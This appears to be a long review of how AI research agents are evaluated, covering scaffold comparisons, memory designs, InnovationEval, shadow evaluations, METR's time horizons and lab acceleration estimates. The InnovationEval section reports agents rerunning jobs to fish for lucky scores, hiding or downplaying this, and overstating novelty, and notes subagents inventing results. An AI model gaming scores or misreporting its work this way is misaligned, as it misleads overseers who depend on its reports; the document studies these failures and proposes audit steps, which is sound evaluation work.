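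The search procedure matters even less once a strong model can run its own code. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compared four procedures over 24 hours: always extending the latest solution, always extending the best, balancing good solutions against neglected ones, and starting from scratch each time. The largest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

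*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning problems. All used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same program for running experiments. Each had 100 experiments per problem and repeated the whole run three times. The score is the improvement over the baseline divided by the range between the worst and best possible results.

Autoresearch averaged 0.192, and The AI Scientist v2, which uses a four-stage tree search, averaged 0.193. AIRA, another tree search, averaged 0.132. The spread between repeats gives each average a standard error of about 0.01, so the top two are indistinguishable, but AIRA trails autoresearch by about four standard errors of the difference. A poor search procedure can therefore lower scores substantially. Part of AIRA's deficit may come from the test itself, because Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor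 and other extras to make the comparison fair.

Of the two leaders, autoresearch scored higher on a privacy task (0.575 to 0.482), and the tree search scored higher on a task about learning image features without labels (0.113 to 0.003). Zou and colleagues suggest that following a single line of edits works when many small edits help, but stalls when few do. They built an agent that starts like autoresearch and branches out when progress stops. Its average score of 0.208 fits their explanation, but its lead is only about one standard error.

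The same group had reached a different conclusion a year earlier, when the first version of *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that agents exploring many ideas did better than those refining a few. That comparison covered three agents, and one of them, Claude Code, often stopped early. In the 2026 study, which used the same editor and number of experiments for every agent, the variety of an agent's solutions had almost no correlation with its final score.

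### Scoring outside the agent's control

An agent also has to choose which version to submit, and a poor choice can lose much of what the search gained. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that in Toledo's experiments, choosing the final version by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. A real agent never sees the test score, but the gap measures how much it loses by choosing the wrong version.

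Earlier researchers had attributed the loss to overfitting, in which an agent adapts its solutions to the validation data. To test this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues moved scoring from the agents to a separate program. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final version. The agents saw only the score that guided the search. The table gives the percentile for the full system and for versions with one change each.

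| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 3.0 Pro | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs instead of eight | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single replies instead of interactive agents | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Eight GPUs with no shared population | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Agents score their own solutions | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 83.1 |

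When the agents scored their own work, they made no progress after the first day. With outside scoring they kept improving, and it made little difference whether the final choice used the search data or the untouched 10%. The main problem was therefore unreliable scoring from lucky data splits and bugs, rather than overfitting. The speedrun already has a fixed outside test, so a scaffold can add less there.

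Much of the benefit of eight GPUs came from the extra computation. Eight GPUs running for 3 hours scored 59.9, only 3.1 points more than one GPU running for 24 hours, which uses the same total GPU time. Upgrading the model added 9.7 points after a day, more than the interactive agents or the shared population did.

### Memory in files and summaries

The strongest evidence that memory helps comes from AiScientist, the system in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. A coordinating agent calls specialists to read papers, plan, write code and run experiments. The agents communicate through shared project files, which include append-only logs, versioned plans and temporary notes. A specialist can read these files to see what others tried before it started.

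Removing the shared files lowered AiScientist's score on PaperBench, the paper-reproduction test, by 6.41 points, from 33.73 to 27.32. This was still 4.74 points above a simple agent with the same model, so the files account for more than half of AiScientist's advantage. On MLE-bench Lite, the medal rate fell from 81.82% to 50%, or from 18 competitions to 11. The share of valid submissions hardly changed, so the files mattered mostly for improving a solution that already worked.

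*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered memory for an agent called ML-Master 2.0. The agent keeps full logs only for its current phase of work. When a phase ends, a language model summarises what the agent learned, and the summary replaces the logs. A third layer holds lessons from other competitions, and the agent retrieves those whose descriptions resemble its new task. On one task, the layered memory kept the context to about 70,000 tokens instead of more than 200,000.

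ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 56.44% of the 75 MLE-bench competitions, with 24 hours for each. The original ML-Master won medals in 29.3%, but it used an older DeepSeek model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. Zhu and colleagues kept the model fixed when they removed the scaffold's layers one at a time on MLE-bench Lite.

| Version of ML-Master 2.0 | Medal rate | Competitions with a medal |
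|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 72.7% | 16 of 22 |
| No phase summaries; all logs stay in the context | 59.1% | 13 |
| No lessons from other competitions | 54.5% | 12 |
| No working logs, and so no phase summaries | 22.7% | 5 |

Each row comes from a single run. The full system won 16 or 17 medals in each of its three main runs, so the drops to 13 and 12 are probably not just luck, though their size is uncertain. The last row reflects more than the loss of memory, because without working logs the agent also can't revise its code in response to results.

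Removing a part shows how much one scaffold depends on it, but a scaffold with a different design may not need that part. AiScientist's specialists start without the project's history, so removing the files leaves them with little more than brief instructions. An agent that works in one continuous session would still have its own history without the files. Some models now accept a million tokens of context, so such a session can run longer before its history must be compressed.

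### One session against elaborate scaffolds

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compares such a session with AiScientist and three other research scaffolds. Its agent, Malena, has a coding tool and a few additions for submitting solutions, checking the hardware and time left, and managing background jobs. Whenever Malena stops, the scaffold prompts it to continue. Each scaffold ran on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with one A100 GPU and 24 hours per competition.

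With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of its four rivals. No rival did significantly better than Malena with any of the models tested. Only MLEvolve, a tree search, had a higher average, and only when both used the small model Gemma 4 31B. Weaker models may therefore still benefit from a search procedure that a stronger model can manage by itself.

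Kaggle competitions are old and public, so the study also used NatureBench, a newer set of 40 scientific problems. The table gives the share of problems on which each agent's best solution beat the published result.

| Model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

Malena's result seems to conflict with AiScientist's large lead in its own paper, but this may partly reflect differences between the tests. On the Kaggle competitions, the AiScientist paper's same-model comparisons included only other research scaffolds, not a plain coding session. The paper also used GLM-5, an earlier model than GLM 5.2. The Malena team may also have tuned its own agent more carefully than the rival systems, though it did fix bugs in those systems and try different settings.

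Malena also cost more to run for the same length of time. It sends the whole session history back to the model at every turn, so a run with GLM 5.2 cost $12.12 in model use, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. The GPU cost between $24 and $85 a day, so the difference in total cost was much smaller in percentage terms.

Helper agents did not improve Malena on a subset of 14 competitions. Working alone, it won medals in 55.7%. Encouraging it to delegate work lowered this to 45.2%, and running three copies on one machine gave 52.4%. When the three copies could message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%. Three copies without messages produced better solutions but were worse at choosing which one to submit. In *AIRA2*, parallel agents helped, but each had its own GPU and they shared scored solutions instead of messages.

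These tests lasted 24 hours, so they don't show whether a single session would keep its lead for a week. Over eight days, an agent may have to compress its context many times, and good notes could matter more.

### METR's comparison of commercial scaffolds

Claude Code and Codex have had far more development than most research scaffolds. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's time horizons missed much of the recent progress because METR used only its own, probably weaker, scaffold. A commenter pointed out that METR had tested Claude Code and Codex.

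METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two scaffolds with METR's own, using one 2025 model for each comparison, and finds no statistically significant difference in time horizon in either case. METR's ReAct scaffold is a plain loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again. In its Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. METR recalculated the time horizons many times with resampled data. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5.

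Some failures seemed to come from the commercial scaffolds' usual role as assistants. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help to a nonexistent user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks instructions against giving up early could help moderately. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its preliminary result.

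The surrounding software can also have a small effect. METR compared five models on the same tasks when it moved its tests from its own platform, Vivaria, to the open-source platform Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on Vivaria. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. On a larger set of tasks, its time horizon was almost the same on the two platforms, at 116 and 119 minutes.

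### Kimi K3 with two scaffolds

Prime Intellect ran Kimi K3 on the speedrun with two scaffolds, Prime Agent and Kimi Code, which is from the model's maker. The best run with Prime Agent reached 2,930 steps in 3.6 days, and the best with Kimi Code reached 2,974 in 5.1 days. This 44-step gap is poor evidence that Prime Agent is better, because two runs of the same model and scaffold usually differ by 54 steps after a day.

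The result doesn't show that the two scaffolds are equally good either. After 24 hours, Prime Agent was ahead by 10 steps, 3,125 to 3,135. If each score is the best of three runs, the margin of error on the difference is about 100 steps, so Kimi Code could be up to about 90 steps better, or Prime Agent up to about 110. Both are large compared with the 165 steps by which Kimi K3 had improved the baseline by then. Detecting a true difference of 44 steps would take about ten runs with each scaffold.

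### Which scaffold supports which claim

A weak scaffold understates a model's ability because some failures come from missing tools or memory. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* ran two models on MLE-bench Lite with two scaffolds, AIDE and AiScientist. With AIDE, Gemini 3 Flash won medals in 45.5% of the competitions and GLM-5 in 34.8%. With AiScientist, both won medals in 81.8%. GLM-5 failed to submit a valid solution in a third of its AIDE runs but always submitted one with AiScientist.

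A task-specific scaffold causes the opposite error, because some of the skill in the result comes from the people who adapted the scaffold. ML-Master 2.0 had lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions, and its medal rate fell by 18 points without them. Those lessons legitimately help with a new Kaggle competition but would help little with the speedrun.

| Scaffold | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
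|---|---|---|
| The same one for every model | One model does better than another in this set-up | It may suit some models better than others |
| Each maker's own | One company's product does better than another's | The score doesn't separate the model from the product |
| The best one available for each model | The model can achieve at least this much | The result depends on how hard people looked for a good scaffold |

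Testing two models in the same scaffold can still favor one of them. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both would put one model at a disadvantage. An evaluator can check for this by running both models in two scaffolds and comparing the score gaps. On PaperBench, GLM-5 led Gemini 3 Flash by 3.3, 1.8 and 3.2 points in three scaffolds, so its lead depended little on the scaffold. On MLE-bench Lite, the gap between the same models went from 10.6 points to zero when the scaffold changed.

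An estimate of how soon agents could speed up a laboratory's research should use the best available scaffold, since the laboratory would use it too. The evaluator should compare candidate scaffolds, including a plain coding session, on practice tasks, then freeze the best one and measure it on new tasks to avoid the winner's curse. If the scaffold rewrites itself during the run, the resources used for those rewrites should count against the agent's budget. A claim about general research ability also requires testing the same scaffold on a second kind of task, without new adaptation.

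## Research without a ready-made score

In the tests described so far, someone had already chosen the problem, and a program could usually score the answer. Much research starts with neither a chosen problem nor an automatic way to score the answer. The researcher has to decide which question to ask, which hypotheses to try, what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. Testing these decisions requires a different kind of judge.

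### Who can judge open-ended work

*Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open scientific problems, points out that research benchmarks usually grade an agent against an anchor, such as a published result or a reference solution. The anchor exists because a person has already done the work. Without an anchor, somebody has to judge the research itself.

The cheapest judge is another language model. In MLR-Bench, agents propose their own ideas on topics from conference workshops, and language models score the finished papers for clarity, novelty and soundness. However, *Into the Unknown* warns that a paper can seem sound even if the agent didn't run the experiments as described.

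Another option is blind peer review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, produced three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is very noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

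Three designs from 2026 use better-informed judges.

| Design | What the agent has to produce | What or who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | A new training method | The gain from a published method that the agent has not seen |
| Shadow evaluation | A paper on the question of an unpublished study | The study's authors |
| METR's evaluation-design task | A new test of AI models | METR's staff, who design such tests themselves |

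### InnovationEval and the SDPO method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures whether an agent can discover a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published. The first round's target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from January 2026 in which a language model learns from its own mistakes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and receives one score for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. SDPO gives the model a correction for every token. The model processes its attempt again, this time with feedback such as an error message or a successful answer from another attempt, and recalculates how probable each token should have been. Training moves the model towards these better-informed probabilities, so that next time it can do without the feedback.

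*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test and its first results. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, nearly twice as many as Fable 5 had used for its best speedrun result. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper. They had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. This meant thinking of ideas, implementing them, analysing the results and deciding when to stop.

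The task still has a metric to improve, but a higher value counts only if a new method produced it. The result is the agent's gain over the baseline as a share of SDPO's gain.

Fable 5's method gained nothing over the baseline. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's gain, the share fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

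Fable 5 had closed most of the gap on the speedrun's optimizer track, but there a good combination of known methods earns full credit.

### Lucky reruns and oversold novelty

Both agents also submitted misleading reports. When they stopped making progress, they reran near-identical training jobs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's report didn't mention them at all.

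Repeating a job is good practice when the agent reports the average, but here the agents kept the best result. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they leave open whether the agents meant to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently.

The agents also made their methods look more original than they were. They described their mechanisms in detail, although these did little. They barely acknowledged existing work that their reasoning showed they had used. Even a reader who checked each sentence and found it true could wrongly conclude that a new idea had improved the model.

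### When the model already knows the method

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Tests of these models could show whether knowing the method was enough, but no longer whether the models would have discovered it themselves. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | Result | Account of the method |
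|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after corrections | Left out the reruns and barely acknowledged earlier work |
| Fable 5 | None | No gain | Mentioned the reruns only in passing |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | The highest score, but below SDPO's | Never mentioned SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Below SDPO's score | Presented a change that added little as the main novelty |
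| Fable 5 | Full text supplied | Below SDPO's score | – |

GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", which is strong evidence that it knew the method by name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly.

Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. This agrees with *ResearchGym*, where agents fell short on two problems even when given a description of the published method. But the task asked for a novel method, so a model that recognised SDPO had a reason to alter it instead of copying it, which may also explain part of the shortfall. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by telling one group of agents to reproduce SDPO exactly and giving another group working code for it. If only the second group matched the published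 score, implementation would be the obstacle.

### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, the agent works on the central question of a study that researchers have written up but not yet published. Those researchers then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

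*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduced this design with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper is about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN's accuracy falls on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers. The alarm also had to stay silent when the data changed without lowering accuracy.

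Each agent used Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for the language model, a separate GPU budget and full internet access. It could ask a subagent and three outside AI tools to review its drafts. The organisers intervened three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

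The authors rejected both papers and were confident in their verdicts.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they could not solve was the OpenClaw bug. This surprised many of the organisers' collaborators. In a survey before the runs, nine of eleven had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews, and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

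The agents also made a few minor but interesting findings. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### Where the agents' research went wrong

The agents tested their hypotheses on small data sets, often synthetic or chosen by hand, and dropped them when the results were poor. The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Within 14 hours, the TabPFN agent had considered and rejected six approaches. It never tried a substantially different one, though it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so these hasty rejections left them with their weakest ones.

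The TabPFN agent then generalized from its failures, claiming that no signal inside the model could improve the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example", because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all of them would fail. A human researcher might have started again, but the agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it had no worthwhile result. That rule may have encouraged it to write up a negative finding.

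Feedback did little to change the agents' direction. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The subagent listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Both agents gave too much weight to the verdict of one outside tool that was more lenient than the others.

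The organisers suggest that AI reviewers might already be better at judging research than agents are at doing it. If so, developers could use the reviewers' scores to train better research agents. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. An evaluator could test for this by also giving the AI reviewer good human-written papers and checking whether it scores them higher.

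The agents also managed their resources badly. They could check their remaining time and money at any moment, but the Personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. They forgot instructions too. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a full review.

### The check with a second model

To find out whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the problems, the organisers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no novel contribution. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one way, by finding and using a data set with real changes over time or place instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes.

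The agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses and began testing its main candidate on a larger scale only when little money remained.

In the shadow evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result, as the Opus 4.8 agents had done. In InnovationEval, the same model hid its reruns. The difference in tasks plausibly explains the contrast, though the scaffolds and instructions may also have differed. InnovationEval had a score that luck could raise, whereas the shadow evaluation had human reviewers who would read the whole argument. Honest reporting on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that an agent's reports are reliable on another.

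Other evidence also suggests the scaffold was not the main problem. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, but the failures were similar in both. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an older model in OpenClaw built and published an iPhone app by itself.

More reasoning did help. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 wrote such poor papers that the organisers didn't send them to the reviewers. They then asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs. It made sweeping changes in response to a single observation, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. Self-improvement loops depend on this kind of scaffold rewriting, but this was only one attempt, and there was no benchmark score to show which changes had worked.

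### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time horizons on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgment.

Leading models are still improving quickly on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

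Results were weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. METR describes recent models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, and models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar". METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, so the bar is apparently lower than what they would need for their own work. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

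One explanation is that developers can train models most easily on problems whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in programming and mathematics because a program can score millions of attempts. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

The update doesn't show how quickly judgment is improving, because it has few tasks of this kind and a change from one verbal rating to another over a year doesn't give a growth rate. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

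The figures for checkable tasks also have weaknesses, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found the doubling time robust, notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that its public data can't rule out. If so, those tasks would seem shorter than they would be for a typical expert, and the growth in time horizons would look slower than it is.

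Company data suggest that success on checkable tasks doesn't carry over fully to everyday work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Faisal also describes estimates that the investor Ramez Naam made from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated real-world horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were about 11 hours and 5 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. These comparisons involve different tasks and definitions of success, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

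### How to audit an agent's report

The agents in InnovationEval wrote plausible reports of work that had achieved little. An evaluator therefore needs to check an agent's report against evidence the agent didn't write. The following steps are based on the failures described above.

1. **Compare the report with the logs.** The scaffold should record every command, job and score in a place the agent can't edit. For each number in the report, find the job and the version of the code that produced it. If no job matches, treat the number as unsupported. Check the subagents' summaries in the same way. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case because it had instructions to check their work.

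2. **Count the runs the report leaves out.** Group the jobs by their settings, so that runs differing only in the seed or a trivial detail appear together. Include crashes and jobs the agent stopped early. If the report gives the best of eight near-identical runs, replace it with the average of all eight, or preferably with the average of fresh runs. This check doesn't depend on an admission like Fable 5's, since another agent could do the same thing without commenting on it.

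3. **Remove the claimed mechanism and measure again.** Train the baseline, the full solution, and the full solution without the mechanism, using the same fresh seeds and the same training time. Suppose they score 50, 56 and 55. The solution gained six points, but removing the mechanism costs only one, so most of the gain came from elsewhere. Then add the mechanism to the baseline by itself, because it may work only in combination with other changes.

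4. **Trace the idea's sources.** Search the agent's reasoning, commands and opened files for the names of papers and methods, as Epoch AI did when it found GPT-6 Astra's search for "SDPO". Question the model about likely sources in a new session too, and have an expert search the literature.

5. **Check that the conclusions follow from the experiments.** List each claim beside the experiments that support it, and note how many alternatives the agent tried and on what data. The TabPFN agent's experiments supported the statement that certain signals had failed on mostly artificial data. They did not support a claim about every possible signal.

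These checks take expert time, and Owen and Bye argue that the need for them reduces the value of using AI for research. Any estimate of the labour an agent saves should therefore subtract the hours people spend on the audit. A laboratory that runs many agents can automate most of the first two steps, but deciding whether an idea is new or a conclusion is justified still requires someone who knows the field.

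### How much one method and two papers can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed across many questions. An agent that produces an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above about 78%. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 failures in a row.

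The reviews and logs are stronger evidence than this count. Both papers scored far below the acceptance threshold, and all runs showed similar failures, including the one with a different model and scaffold. But the third run reused the TabPFN question, so it adds little evidence about other topics. The two questions also represent only one kind of research, and agents might do better on less ambitious studies that extend existing work.

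The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the organisers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disclosed this and released the reviews, along with the logs and code for the paper that is now public. As a further check, other experts on the same topics could review the human and AI papers without knowing which was which.

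InnovationEval compares agents with a single human method, SDPO, which was chosen because it worked. Many other human attempts to improve post-training presumably failed and were never published, and a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match SDPO. The result shows that the agents did not equal one successful project, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher who has the same resources. To measure that, Epoch AI would need to give several human teams the same task and resources.

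According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the organisers did not use it for their main runs. If those limits affected its InnovationEval result, a version without them might have done better. Fable 5 still led the August speedrun despite the limits.

Neither InnovationEval nor the shadow evaluations have yet tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model. METR (2026) evaluated it before release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because it performed strongly on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test, which will need a target paper that the newer models have not seen. The organisers of the shadow evaluations plan to use more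 papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 as the agents.

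## From test runs to the pace of AI progress

A test run shows what an agent can do with one problem, but the pace of AI progress depends on how quickly a whole laboratory produces better models. In METR's speedrun test, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, which would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. To estimate how much this would speed up a laboratory, an evaluator would need to know how much of the laboratory's work resembles the speedrun, whether the agent's changes help large models, and what researchers do with the time they save.

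The evaluator can also start by measuring how fast a laboratory's models are improving, then estimate how much of any acceleration comes from AI. As METR notes, this requires estimating how much everything else contributed. Models also improve because of more chips, more staff and methods that people invent.

### Research tests in system cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards have included short research tests. In a typical Anthropic task, the model has to speed up a small program, such as one that trains a tiny language model, and is scored on how much faster the program runs. OpenAI has used MLE-bench, PaperBench and tasks from its own research code. The companies use the results to judge whether a model is good enough at AI research to need stricter safeguards.

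These tests were useful while models did badly on them. In November 2025, the LessWrong user wunan pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to saturating every AI research test in its system card, meaning it had nearly reached the highest score each test could usefully measure. A saturated test can't rule out that a model could do much harder work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document of that name, reports that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated.

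Staff surveys are a poor replacement. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR reviewed a survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked in the report how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

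Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, now have a threshold for this earlier stage. Under the version in force since July, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

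Small differences in the estimated speed-up matter when it is close to the threshold of two. Anthropic's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

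OpenAI also ties safeguards to capability through its Preparedness Framework. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed. Limiting one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory.

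### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct outside measurement of a laboratory's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

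METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year ago. METR's claim is narrower because METR is uncertain how scores on well-specified tasks relate to broader real-world ability.

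| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

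Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

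METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

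### How the capability index works

The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks, by estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

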